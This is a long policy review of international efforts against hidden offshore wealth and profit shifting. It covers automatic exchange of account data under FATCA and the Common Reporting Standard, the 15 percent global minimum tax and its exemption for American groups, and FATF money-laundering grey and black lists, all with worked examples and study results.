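FATCA's threat works because banks everywhere hold American shares and bonds for their clients. A bank that refused to comply would have made those investments less profitable for all of these clients, including those with no other connection to the United States. Complying was a smaller burden, since FATCA required data only on Americans. Foreign governments negotiated terms between 2012 and 2014, the first data arrived in 2015, and almost all financial institutions agreed to report. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, counts 113 countries with FATCA agreements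 by 2022.

Other governments wanted the same data about their own residents. In September 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the global standard, and in 2014 the OECD wrote the rules, called the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The rules specify which accounts a bank must report, how it identifies the owners and what it sends. Two countries must still agree to exchange data, but they no longer negotiate the terms of each treaty. A few countries sent their first data in 2017, and Switzerland and most other large havens followed in 2018.

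According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*, 116 jurisdictions had started exchanging account data by December 2025 and 13 more had promised to start by 2028. In 2024, participating jurisdictions exchanged data on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. Much of that money was never hidden, because the standard also covers ordinary savings held outside tax havens and many business accounts.

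The standard is reciprocal, so a country receives data only if it can collect and protect data of its own, which many poor countries cannot do. The OECD asked every member of its tax transparency forum to join except developing countries without a financial centre, according to its *Automatic exchange of information ratings*. The exception made sense for closing havens, since these countries were not havens, but it also left out countries whose own rich residents keep money abroad.

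### What automatic exchange did to hidden wealth

The first evidence again came from bank deposits. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the new standard reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.5 percent. According to the International Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, they compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries between 2014 and 2017. The standard should not have reduced deposits in the other countries, so those deposits show what would have happened in the havens without it.

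The 11.5 percent is close to the 11 percent that Johannesen and Zucman found for a single treaty, but the two figures mean different things. In 2009 each treaty covered one pair of countries, and depositors could move their money to dozens of other havens. By 2017 all the usual large havens had signed up, though Casi and colleagues found that the United States, which had not, was becoming an attractive place for the money. Their data also end before Switzerland and most other large havens had sent any account data, so they mainly capture what people did in anticipation of the exchange.

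Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) later reached similar conclusions with more detailed BIS data. In *Automatic for the (tax) people*, they found that households accounted for most of the fall in haven deposits and that some of them moved money to havens outside the system. Economic Policy's *Tackling tax evasion* adds that this movement shows up only in the havens that report household deposits separately, and not in the larger group that reports households and companies together.

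Researchers cannot tell from deposit figures whether money that left a haven returned to its owner's home country, or whether money that stayed is now declared for tax. They need data on individual taxpayers, and the fullest so far comes from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 foreign account reports a year to tax and wealth records for the whole Danish population. They looked at whether owners brought hidden money home, whether they began to declare it, and whether the tax office became able to catch those who still did not.

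Researchers measured how much money returned from havens using records of bank transfers to Danish households. Some transfers came from the recipient's own haven account, and others from someone else's, for example as wages or fees. Both kinds grew at the same pace until 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 percent relative to the others. Most of the rise came from the richest 1 percent of taxpayers, and more than half from the richest 0.1 percent.

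This money had almost certainly been hidden. When it arrived, the recipients' recorded wealth in Denmark rose by the same amount, but the wealth they declared abroad did not fall, as it would have if they had been declaring the money. Three years later they were paying 2.2 kroner more in tax each year for every 100 kroner brought home.

The number of Danes declaring foreign investment income also rose, from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. People started declaring in the first year for which the country holding their account exchanged data, which was 2016 for some countries and 2017 for others. Most of the new declarations were small. From 2018 the tax office also wrote to some account holders to say that it had their details. In June 2018 about 8 percent of those who got a letter corrected their return from two years earlier, compared with less than 1 percent of those who got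 no letter.

The third change was the hardest to measure, because a gap between a bank's report and a tax return does not prove evasion. Boas and colleagues had the tax office audit 543 of the 3,655 taxpayers with the largest gaps. They estimated that 78 percent of the whole group had underreported. Among the 100 with the largest gaps, only about 45 percent had. For most of the rest, the bank data was wrong or the taxpayer had put the income in the wrong box.

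The table puts these estimates together for wealth that Danes held abroad in their own names.

| Wealth that would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brought home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Left abroad but newly declared | 6.0 | 20% |
| Still undeclared, but an audit could now find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

For the third row, the audits recovered only about 30 percent of what they could have found. Counting only the recovered amount, evasion fell by 67 percent. Boas and colleagues round their overall estimate to 70 percent.

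Their calculation leaves out money moved into a villa or another asset the standard does not cover, which would make the fall look too large. But they also estimated the total from 2007 investment statistics, which do not depend on the new data, and got nearly the same 30 billion kroner. The two figures should have been further apart if Danes had moved a lot of money out of sight. The evidence on shell companies is thinner, but transfers from haven accounts that belonged on paper to someone in another haven rose by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group, so their owners did react.

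Denmark has a well-funded tax office and unusually good records. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's summary of the study, warns that developing countries may gain less because they have less capacity to process the reports. Still, Boas and colleagues cite newer studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements, and South Africa and Colombia are both poorer than Denmark.

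### The American exception

The United States collects data about Americans from banks all over the world and sends back much less. Only some countries have an agreement that entitles them to data in return. Even under these agreements, American banks report the income on an account but not the balance, and they do not have to identify the beneficial owner of a company's account. If the French depositor had used an American bank instead of a Swiss one, holding the account through her Panamanian company would probably have hidden her name from France.

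This matters most for Latin Americans, who keep 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States, according to Godar and Vergara's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026). Automatic exchange could formally cover 76 percent of Latin American offshore wealth, but 32 percentage points of that depend on American reports. If those reports contain little information, actual coverage is 44 percent. Europeans and Central Asians are less exposed, with 13 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States.

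As of April 2026 the United States had still not joined the standard. Godar and Vergara ask it to share more account data, especially with Latin America, but other governments have little leverage over it. FATCA worked because foreign banks could not do without the American market, and American banks do not depend as much on any other country's market.

### Property, crypto-assets and passports

Other gaps come from the definition of an account. The standard covers bank deposits, shares, bonds and some insurance products, but not real estate, and it did not originally cover crypto-assets. Parrinello cites research by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, which found that owners responded by moving roughly $45 billion into British property, about 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016.

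In December 2025, 26 jurisdictions agreed to exchange data on foreign-owned property, according to Accounting Times' *OECD welcomes international agreement to boost offshore real estate transparency* (2025). A month later, Parrinello counted 50 that had committed and expected the first exchanges in 2028. The agreement is weaker than the one for bank accounts. No bank or other third party has to report in a standard form. Governments will share only what they already hold, such as land registry entries, so a country with a poor register will have little to send.

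Crypto-assets have a stricter regime, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), which works much like the standard for accounts. Crypto exchanges and wallet providers report their users' identities, balances and transactions to the local tax office, which passes them to the country where each user lives. By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to CARF, and the OECD expects the first data exchanges in 2027. Since 129 have committed to exchanging account data, at least 54 have committed to reporting bank accounts but not crypto-assets, and a crypto exchange can move to one of them more easily than a Swiss bank could. Nobody reports the holdings of people who keep crypto-assets without a provider.

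Depositors can cause banks to send reports to the wrong country by buying a second citizenship, which some states sell for as little as $100,000. If the French depositor shows her bank a new passport, it may report her account to the country that issued it, even though she still lives in France. Parrinello cites Langenmayr and Zyska, who found that haven deposits from countries with such schemes rose by about 50 percent after the schemes began. Governments have done less about this than about property or crypto-assets, and in January 2026 Parrinello was still asking them to act on abusive schemes.

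### Banks that report badly

Some reports never arrive even though both countries take part in the exchange. Boas and colleagues identified Danes who had sent money to or from their own account at a particular foreign bank in two successive years. This showed that the account was open in between, so Denmark should have received a report from the bank. For 2019 there were 20,383 such people, and the Danish tax office could match only 48 percent of them to a report.

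The Danish tax office was partly at fault, since it matched only 68 percent of all the reports it received to a taxpayer. If it did equally well with this group, banks failed to report about 30 percent of the group's accounts ((68 − 48)/68 = 0.29). The missing accounts were smaller than average and held about 17 percent of the group's foreign wealth. Havens did about as well as rich countries on this test. The worst results came from non-havens outside the OECD, where banks often have no experience of reporting income to their own tax offices.

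These people held accounts in their own names. The owners of company accounts are harder to identify, and those accounts hold much more money on average. In data from 16 countries that Parrinello summarises, companies and other legal entities held 3 percent of the accounts but 48 percent of the wealth. About half of that wealth was in companies that the banks had classed as active, so no tax office learned who owned them. Even among passive companies, Denmark and Britain could match only about 60 percent to an owner, while matching rates for individuals ranged from 82 to 96 percent.

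A bank can also pass on the duty to report. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin used leaked data from an Isle of Man bank and found that the rules excused it from reporting 81 percent of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The duty fell instead on smaller firms, such as trust companies and investment funds. A shell company can count as one of these firms if an outside manager runs part of its investments. The French depositor's company, which she controls, would then be responsible for reporting her.

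The OECD checks compliance through peer reviews, in which governments examine each other's laws and enforcement. Its *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* reports that 97 percent of jurisdictions have exchanged data as promised. That figure measures whether they sent files and gives little information about what the files contained. Boas and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 36 percent of 101 jurisdictions did not fully comply. Parrinello reports that evaders brought up to 73 percent more money home from havens that enforced the standard strictly, but did not react where enforcement was weak.

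Parrinello proposes requiring banks to report every account they hold and barring them from delegating the reporting to smaller firms. Banks have a reputation to lose, and they already collect most of the information under money-laundering rules. The change would also leave far fewer institutions to inspect. It looks like the most valuable fix available, but as of January 2026 it was still a proposal.

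### How much ended and how much moved

Offshore wealth has shown no clear trend since 2001 as a share of either world output or households' financial wealth. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023*, estimate it from a flaw in international statistics. When a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss account, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them. French statisticians do not see the shares, and Swiss statisticians rightly leave them out because they are not Swiss property. Countries together therefore report more liabilities than assets, and most of the gap is offshore wealth. Adding bank deposits brings the estimate to about $13 trillion for 2023, or about 10 percent of world output and 7 percent of households' financial wealth.

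Tax offices can now see far more offshore wealth than they once could. In 2007 and 2008, owners hid 90 to 95 percent of it from them. Oxfam (2026) puts the untaxed amount at $3.55 trillion in 2024, a little over a quarter of Faye and colleagues' total for 2023. Oxfam's figure comes from scenarios that the EU Tax Observatory based on the Danish results, so it relies largely on assumptions about other countries. Parrinello's finding is less encouraging, as havens report about 40 percent less wealth under the standard than they are estimated to hold.

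If the hidden share is now between a quarter and two-fifths, then $3 trillion to $5 trillion is hidden. At the old rate of 90 percent, the amount would be almost $12 trillion. Automatic exchange has therefore probably exposed more than half of the wealth that would otherwise be hidden, though tax offices do not always tax the accounts they can see.

Movement to places outside the standard explains only part of the offshore wealth that is still hidden. The United States' share of offshore wealth grew from 2 percent in 2001 to 10 percent, or about $1.3 trillion, in 2023, but some of that growth came before the standard existed, and some of the owners pay their taxes. Switzerland's share fell from almost half before the financial crisis to 22 percent, but much of the corresponding gain elsewhere went to Hong Kong, Singapore and Britain, which all take part in the standard. A larger amount has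 probably stayed in participating havens, where shell companies and poor reporting keep it hidden. Signing up the last holdouts would not solve this problem of nominal compliance.

Automatic exchange succeeded where the treaties of 2009 had failed, partly because the large havens joined at about the same time. Automatic reports also made detection far more likely than requests had. No country has tried one change without the other, so it is hard to say how much of the success is due to the timing.

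The benefits have gone mainly to richer countries. By 2025, 41 developing countries were exchanging data, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, and Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda had just started. Those that take part can gain a lot. In 2024 they received data on accounts worth €2.7 trillion and sent data on accounts worth €440 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). Godar and Vergara suggest sending data to the poorest countries without asking for any in return. They estimate that 37 percent of the offshore wealth of sub-Saharan Africans falls outside every form of automatic exchange, as does 48 percent of the offshore wealth of people in the Middle East and North Africa. The owners of this wealth have had little reason to move or declare it.

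## The global minimum tax and profits left in a haven

A company can use a haven without hiding anything. Suppose a French drug company sells a medicine for 200 and spends 100 on making and selling it, all in France. It would owe 25 percent French tax on its profit of 100. Instead it transfers the patent to a subsidiary in a haven that taxes profits at 3 percent, and pays the subsidiary 100 a year to use it. This royalty is a business cost, so the French profit falls to zero and the subsidiary reports a profit of 100. The group's tax falls from 25 to 3, although its laboratory, factory and customers are still in France.

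This is called profit shifting. It is generally legal if the royalty is what an unrelated company would have paid, but no one else owns the same patent, so there is seldom a market price to compare it with. The French tax office may already know about both the subsidiary and the royalty, so more data alone would not solve the problem.

### How much profit moves

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022) that multinationals shift 36 percent of the profits they make outside their home countries to havens. They compared foreign-owned companies in each haven with local ones, and in several low-tax countries the foreign-owned companies were about ten times as profitable. For example, if local companies make a profit of 40 for every 100 they pay in wages and foreign-owned companies make 400, the researchers count the extra 360 as shifted profit.

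According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, *The missing profits of nations*, multinationals earn less than local firms outside havens, and local firms in havens do about as well as local firms elsewhere. The data therefore fit neither innocent explanation for the gap, that multinationals are more profitable everywhere or that havens are especially profitable places. Tørsløv and colleagues also found that American groups shift twice as much profit as others, relative to their foreign earnings.

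Critics of an earlier version mostly objected to how people would read the figure. Forstater (2018), in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, praised the data work but warned that readers could mistake the share of profits shifted for the revenue that governments might gain. In the French example, 100 of profit moves but France loses only 25 in tax. Hodge, in *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, objected to treating the use of low-tax countries as evasion, which is more a dispute about whether the practice is wrong than about its size. The method itself has a weakness, because it counts all unusual profitability as shifting, even when a subsidiary does more valuable work than local firms.

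### Three chances to collect the same tax

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a plan that included a minimum tax of 15 percent, which the OECD calls Pillar Two. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Groups must meet the minimum in each country separately, so high taxes in France cannot make up for low taxes in a haven. If a group has paid too little somewhere, three rules determine who may collect the difference, in this order:

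1. The country where the group reports the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, the parent company's home country can charge the parent.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it and divide it among themselves. This is the backstop.

In the French example, the haven has taxed the profit of 100 at 3 percent, so 12 remains to be collected. The table shows who gets it.

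| Who applies the rules | Haven collects | France collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The haven | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| France but not the haven | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other countries where the group operates | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

Once France applies the parent charge, the haven's low rate no longer saves the French group anything. The haven can collect the 12 itself without making the group worse off, and if it refuses, France collects it. Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus (2022), in *Pillar 2: Rule Order, Incentives, and Tax Competition*, pointed out that the domestic top-up tax changes who benefits from the system, because it lets the low-tax country collect before the parent's home country.

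The rules also remove the advantage that made the last haven so expensive to buy out in Elsayyad and Konrad's model. Under the minimum tax, a haven that stays out alone cannot offer a French group a lower tax rate, so nobody has to pay the haven to join.

France also does not need the haven's permission in each case. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that members of the forum behind the tax do not have to adopt the rules, but have agreed to let other members apply them. A haven that belongs to the forum has therefore already agreed that other members may tax the profits it leaves untaxed.

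The profit may still stay in the haven. On every 100 of profit it shifts, the French group now pays 15 there instead of 25 at home, so it saves 10, down from 22. If the haven has a domestic top-up tax, France gains only when a group stops shifting profit because the saving is smaller.

### The exemption for staff and assets

The minimum tax exempts a "routine" return on real activity and taxes only the remaining profit, as Devereux, Simmler and colleagues explain in *What Is the Substance-Based Carve-Out under Pillar 2?* (2021). The exempt amount will eventually be 5 percent of payroll plus 5 percent of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines. Both percentages are higher in the first ten years.

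A subsidiary that only holds a patent has almost no staff or machines, so it owes nearly the full top-up of 12. If the subsidiary runs a factory in the haven, with a payroll of 200 and equipment worth 400, it can exempt 10 of its 100 profit for its staff and 20 for its equipment. The top-up is then 12 percent of the remaining 70, or 8.4. With the haven's own tax of 3, the subsidiary's profit is taxed 11.4 in total.

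If the haven cut its ordinary tax to zero, the top-up would be 15 percent of 70, so the factory would pay only 10.5. This is why Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus concluded that countries still have a reason to cut their ordinary corporate tax, perhaps to zero, while collecting the top-up. The minimum tax limits competition for paper profits much more than competition for factories.

In January 2026 the forum made the rules for factories more generous. Groups may now count certain tax incentives as tax paid, provided the incentives depend on spending or production in the country. The usual limit is 5.5 percent of payroll or of the depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater. With a payroll of 200, the factory could owe 15 in ordinary tax, get 11 back as an incentive, and still count as having paid 15. Under the payroll limit, a patent subsidiary with a payroll of 2 could get back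 only about 0.1.

### Havens that adopted the tax

About 55 jurisdictions were applying the minimum tax by 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*. Far more had agreed to the plan, and China and India are among those that have taken no substantial steps towards it. But many countries that attract shifted profits have joined. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) lists Bahrain, Ireland, Switzerland and the UAE as low-tax countries with domestic top-up taxes. These taxes apply only to groups above the revenue threshold, so the countries can keep their old rates for smaller companies. Barbados also has a top-up tax, and Liechtenstein has applied the minimum tax since January 2024.

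Bermuda went further and introduced a corporate income tax for large groups in 2025. By September 2026, the territory of about 64,000 people had collected more than $1 billion from the tax (Solomon, 2026, *Burt: More than $1bn in CIT payments made to date*). The number of exempted companies, the type that foreigners use to do business from Bermuda, fell below 10,000 for the first time in at least six years (Kent, 2026, *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*). Some companies may have left because of the tax, though many exempted companies are too small to owe it. The chairman of the island's association of international companies expects lower receipts in future (Fox, 2026, *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns*).

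Guernsey also expects to collect far more than it first estimated. Its treasury chief told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax, according to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026).

Ireland's ordinary corporate tax rate is 12.5 percent. The 15 percent minimum rate brought in an extra €1 billion in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). The government expects the minimum rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax in November, but part of that came from unexpectedly high profits in the technology sector.

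These receipts confirm that a haven can benefit from joining, and suggest that a lot of profit is still there. Speck quotes Andrew Leahey of Drexel University, who would judge the tax by whether multinationals pay more overall and have less reason to shift profits, rather than by what havens collect.

### The first evidence from companies

The OECD has tried to measure the first of these. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, its study of company accounts for 2024, compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The two should otherwise have developed in much the same way. Effective tax rates rose above the threshold, and the study found no statistically significant fall in those groups' investment or employment. According to a news report carried by WDEZ, the OECD estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion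 in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue.

The rise in tax rates is good evidence about groups near the threshold. The worldwide revenue figure is less certain, because the largest multinationals have more patents to move and more tax lawyers than a group with revenue of €800 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the tax, argues that one year is too short to rule out harm to investment. The full effect on havens did not show in 2024, because Bermuda and the UAE started only in 2025.

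No comparable measurement of profit shifting exists yet, so the estimates come from models. The OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent and raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year, compared with having no such tax. On these figures, more than half of the shifting would continue. The Cato Institute notes that the OECD had earlier forecast a revenue gain of 6.5 to 8.1 percent. The midpoint has fallen by about 40 percent, but the OECD has also changed its data and methods, so the fall can't be attributed to any single cause.

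### The exemption for American groups

Since the earlier forecast, the rules have changed so that American groups no longer face all three. The United States never adopted the minimum tax, but other countries could have applied it to American companies. For example, if an American group owned its haven subsidiary through a Dutch holding company, the Netherlands could have charged that company, and the backstop could have covered any remaining tax.

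On 5 January 2026 the forum agreed to exempt groups from both the parent charge and the backstop if their home country's tax system meets certain tests. The OECD's text requires a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, a 15 percent minimum tax at home, and a broad tax on foreign profits, including profits that subsidiaries have not paid out to their parents. There must also be no material risk that groups pay less than 15 percent on either their domestic or their foreign profits. Only the United States has qualified so far, and other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

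The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later. American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in every country that has them, and the United States must give them credit for those taxes on the same terms as other foreign taxes. Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) adds that countries must put the exemption into their own rules before groups can use it, and that the EU has confirmed it.

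The test for foreign profits is looser than the global rules because it considers a group's foreign operations together. Suppose an American group earns 100 in a haven taxed at 3 percent and 100 in another country taxed at 27 percent. Its average rate is 15 percent, but the global rules would still require another 12 in tax on the haven profit. If the haven has no domestic top-up tax, other countries can no longer collect that 12, and the United States may not collect all of it either.

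This gives havens a reason to drop their top-up taxes if most of their clients are American. Suppose a haven hosts 1,000 of profit, and in the worst case every American group would leave for a haven without the tax. If it keeps its top-up tax, it collects 15 percent from the groups that stay. If it drops the tax, every group stays, but it collects only its ordinary 3 percent, or 30. If 60 percent of the profit belongs to American groups, the haven collects 60 by keeping the tax and 30 by dropping it. Dropping the tax brings in more only if the American share exceeds 80 percent. A haven that also cares about jobs and fees might drop it at a lower share.

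A haven cannot easily avoid this choice by charging only the other groups. According to City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, a top-up tax counts under the rules only if it does not discriminate, although a haven could still abandon the tax altogether. In September 2026 the forum closed a related gap, though the exemption for American groups remained in place. Under the forum's guidance, listed on the OECD's page *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, taxes that a country makes explicitly conditional do not count towards the 15 percent.

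### Why other governments agreed

The G7 group of rich democracies had accepted the exemption in June 2025 on the ground that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits strictly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). Its other members also had reason to fear retaliation, because Congress was considering extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American groups. Congress dropped the plan after the G7 agreed. When the wider forum adopted the exemption, the OECD's business advisory body welcomed it partly because it "averts potential retaliatory tax measures", as Bloomberg Government reported in *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026).

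Governments also kept the power to tax American subsidiaries on their own territory. The forum promised to review the arrangement by 2029. It will look for groups that move their headquarters to benefit and for rising profits in low-tax countries without top-up taxes. Members have committed to act on any substantial risk they find, but have not agreed what they would do.

Critics summarised by RegFollower say the deal favours powerful multinationals and gives up billions in revenue, and that leadership on tax reform is passing from the OECD to the United Nations. Fair Tax Mark, which also campaigns for companies to pay more tax, disagrees in *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*. As long as countries such as Ireland and Bermuda keep taxing American groups, those groups are not free of the minimum tax everywhere, contrary to a view that Fair Tax Mark reports.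 The more serious worry is that some of these countries might stop doing so.

### Small havens and large home countries

Devereux, in a working paper on the 2021 agreement, argued that the countries where large multinationals have their headquarters had enough reason to adopt the tax, and that once they did, the countries hosting subsidiaries would follow. Bermuda and Guernsey behaved much as this argument predicts. The United States did not, which is the case the backstop was meant to handle. Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, had called the backstop's power to enforce the system "illusory". Other governments exempted American groups from the backstop, which supports Cui's doubt in the case of the largest economy.

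The backstop still applies to groups from China and India, so it may still influence countries with less power to retaliate. But the system can withstand a small haven's refusal only while enough large countries are willing to collect the tax the haven leaves. It also depends on those countries being able to act in the haven's place, which many other rules don't allow. France can collect tax that a haven chose not to collect, but it cannot arrest a fugitive there.

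## Money-laundering blacklists and the banks that enforce them

France cannot inspect a haven's banks either, but it can warn its own banks about them. The international regime against money laundering works largely through such warnings, and banks carry out most of the punishment.

Money laundering is disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend them openly. It usually takes three steps, known as placement, layering and integration. Suppose a drug gang has €1 million in cash. In placement, the gang mixes the cash with the real takings of a restaurant it owns and pays it all into the restaurant's account. In layering, the restaurant pays invoices from a company abroad, which passes the money on to other companies until the police can no longer easily trace it. In integration, the last company lends the money to a gang member, who buys a flat with what looks like an ordinary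 loan but is really the gang's own money.

Online fraudsters can often skip placement, the step of getting cash into the financial system, because their victims pay by bank transfer or in crypto-assets. Havens are most useful for layering, which means moving money around to hide its origin. Investigators need to make another request for legal assistance for each border the money crosses, and the trail may end at a company with no recorded beneficial owner. Banks are therefore supposed to identify their customers and the people behind them, keep records and report suspicious payments, but a launderer needs only one bank that fails to do so.

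### A regime without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the standards against money laundering. Its 40 Recommendations cover matters such as bank supervision, confiscation and company ownership. No treaty obliges a country to follow them, and the FATF cannot fine a government or a bank.

The FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to the rest of the network, which covers more than 200 jurisdictions in total.

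Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction and grade its laws against the 40 Recommendations and its results in 11 areas, such as prosecuting launderers. The FATF added the grades for results in the round of evaluations that began in 2014, because many countries were complying in name only.

A country with poor grades comes up for review. In the 2014 round, a country qualified if it did badly on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or if its results were graded Low or Moderate in nine of the 11 areas and Low in at least two. It then normally had a year to improve. If it did too little, its government could commit to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF placed it under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. The four countries added in 2026 joined 17 to 20 months after their evaluations, according to the dates in the FATF's *grey list* (2026).

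To leave the list, a country must complete its plan and pass an inspection. Monaco committed to a plan in June 2024. Two years later the FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed it and ordered a visit to check that the reforms were working and had lasting political support. The FATF removed Monaco from the list in October 2026.

A country that will not cooperate or fails to carry out its plan can end up on the black list, formally a "call for action". The FATF then asks all countries to apply stricter checks to business with that country and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing its banks' foreign branches. Myanmar went from the grey list to the black list in 2022 after missing its deadlines.

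Countries that miss their deadlines do not always move to the black list. Haiti has missed every deadline since it joined the grey list in 2021, but the FATF has kept it there, citing Haiti's political commitment and the severity of its security crisis. The FATF therefore distinguishes to some extent between states that are unable to comply and those that are unwilling. Banks may treat both alike, since the risk of handling dirty money can be just as high.

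### Why banks react

A small bank in Laos cannot make dollar payments on its own. It needs an account with a larger bank, known as a correspondent, that has access to the American payment system. Suppose the correspondent earns $300,000 a year from the Laotian bank and spends $200,000 checking its payments. If putting Laos on the grey list raises the cost of those checks to $350,000, the correspondent loses $50,000 a year. It can then charge more or close the account without any government ordering it to. It would probably keep a client bank that brought in $3 million a year, so small and poor countries tend to lose service first.

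Regulators pass the FATF's findings on to the firms they supervise. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF does not ask for stricter checks on grey-listed countries, but the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to weigh their risks. The European Union normally adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, for which stricter checks are compulsory.

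Large penalties against other banks also make risky clients unattractive, even those who would bring in a few hundred thousand dollars in fees. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement" in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). In her account, foreign banks move business away from a listed country, and the country's own banks then press their government for new laws. The punishment requires no vote by the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can block sanctions. Some proposals for governing AI borrow this design.

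In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, Morse tested part of the argument by examining how quickly countries criminalized terrorist financing in the form the FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner than comparable unlisted ones, especially if their economies were closely tied to international finance. That pattern fits her explanation better than the idea that governments simply want to avoid embarrassment, since embarrassment should not depend on foreign lending. But she measured only the passage of laws, and a government could pass one to satisfy foreign banks and then seldom use it.

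Blacklists also weaken the advantage of being the last haven. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, the last haven raises its fees, but a blacklisted haven cannot easily do this because clients have trouble getting their money in and out.

### How much money leaves

The largest estimate of the damage comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of national income. Foreign direct investment fell by 3 percent of national income, and bank loans and similar flows fell by 3.6 percent.

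Countries often join the list during a war, a banking crisis or a corruption scandal, any of which could drive investors away on its own. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political conditions to control for. This reduces the problem, but it cannot remove the effect of a crisis missing from their data.

Studies of payments and bank flows find much less of an effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The study found little sign of an effect on trade. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) found no consistent effect of listing on cross-border bank flows.

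The results can be partly reconciled, because a single large investor who cancels a project can cut capital inflows sharply while barely changing the number of payments. Still, a loss of 7.6 percent of national income should show up in other statistics, so it is safer to treat the IMF figure as an upper estimate than as a typical cost.

None of these studies measures what governments do to avoid being listed. If a country passes new laws during its one-year grace period and stays off the list, the threat has worked, but the country appears in the data as never listed.

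### From the first blacklist to October 2026

The FATF published its first blacklist in June 2000, with 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories". It examined 47 jurisdictions over two years and listed 23 of them in all. One was Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that had licensed some 400 banks with no physical presence there. The FATF called for countermeasures against Nauru in 2001, and Nauru abolished its shell banks over the next few years. Myanmar was the last country removed, and the list was empty by October 2006.

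Robert Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, examined banking data for 38 havens and found no large or consistent fall in their business after international organisations blacklisted them. Governments may have complied because they feared future losses. The FATF added no more names to its blacklist after 2002, partly because the IMF and many of the countries concerned objected that it was judging non-members by rules they had never accepted.

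The financial crisis revived the practice. In 2009 the G20 asked the FATF to identify countries that fell short, and the grey and black lists took roughly their present form in 2010. FATF members can now be listed too. Iceland was on the grey list for a year from October 2019, and Türkiye and South Africa have also been on it.

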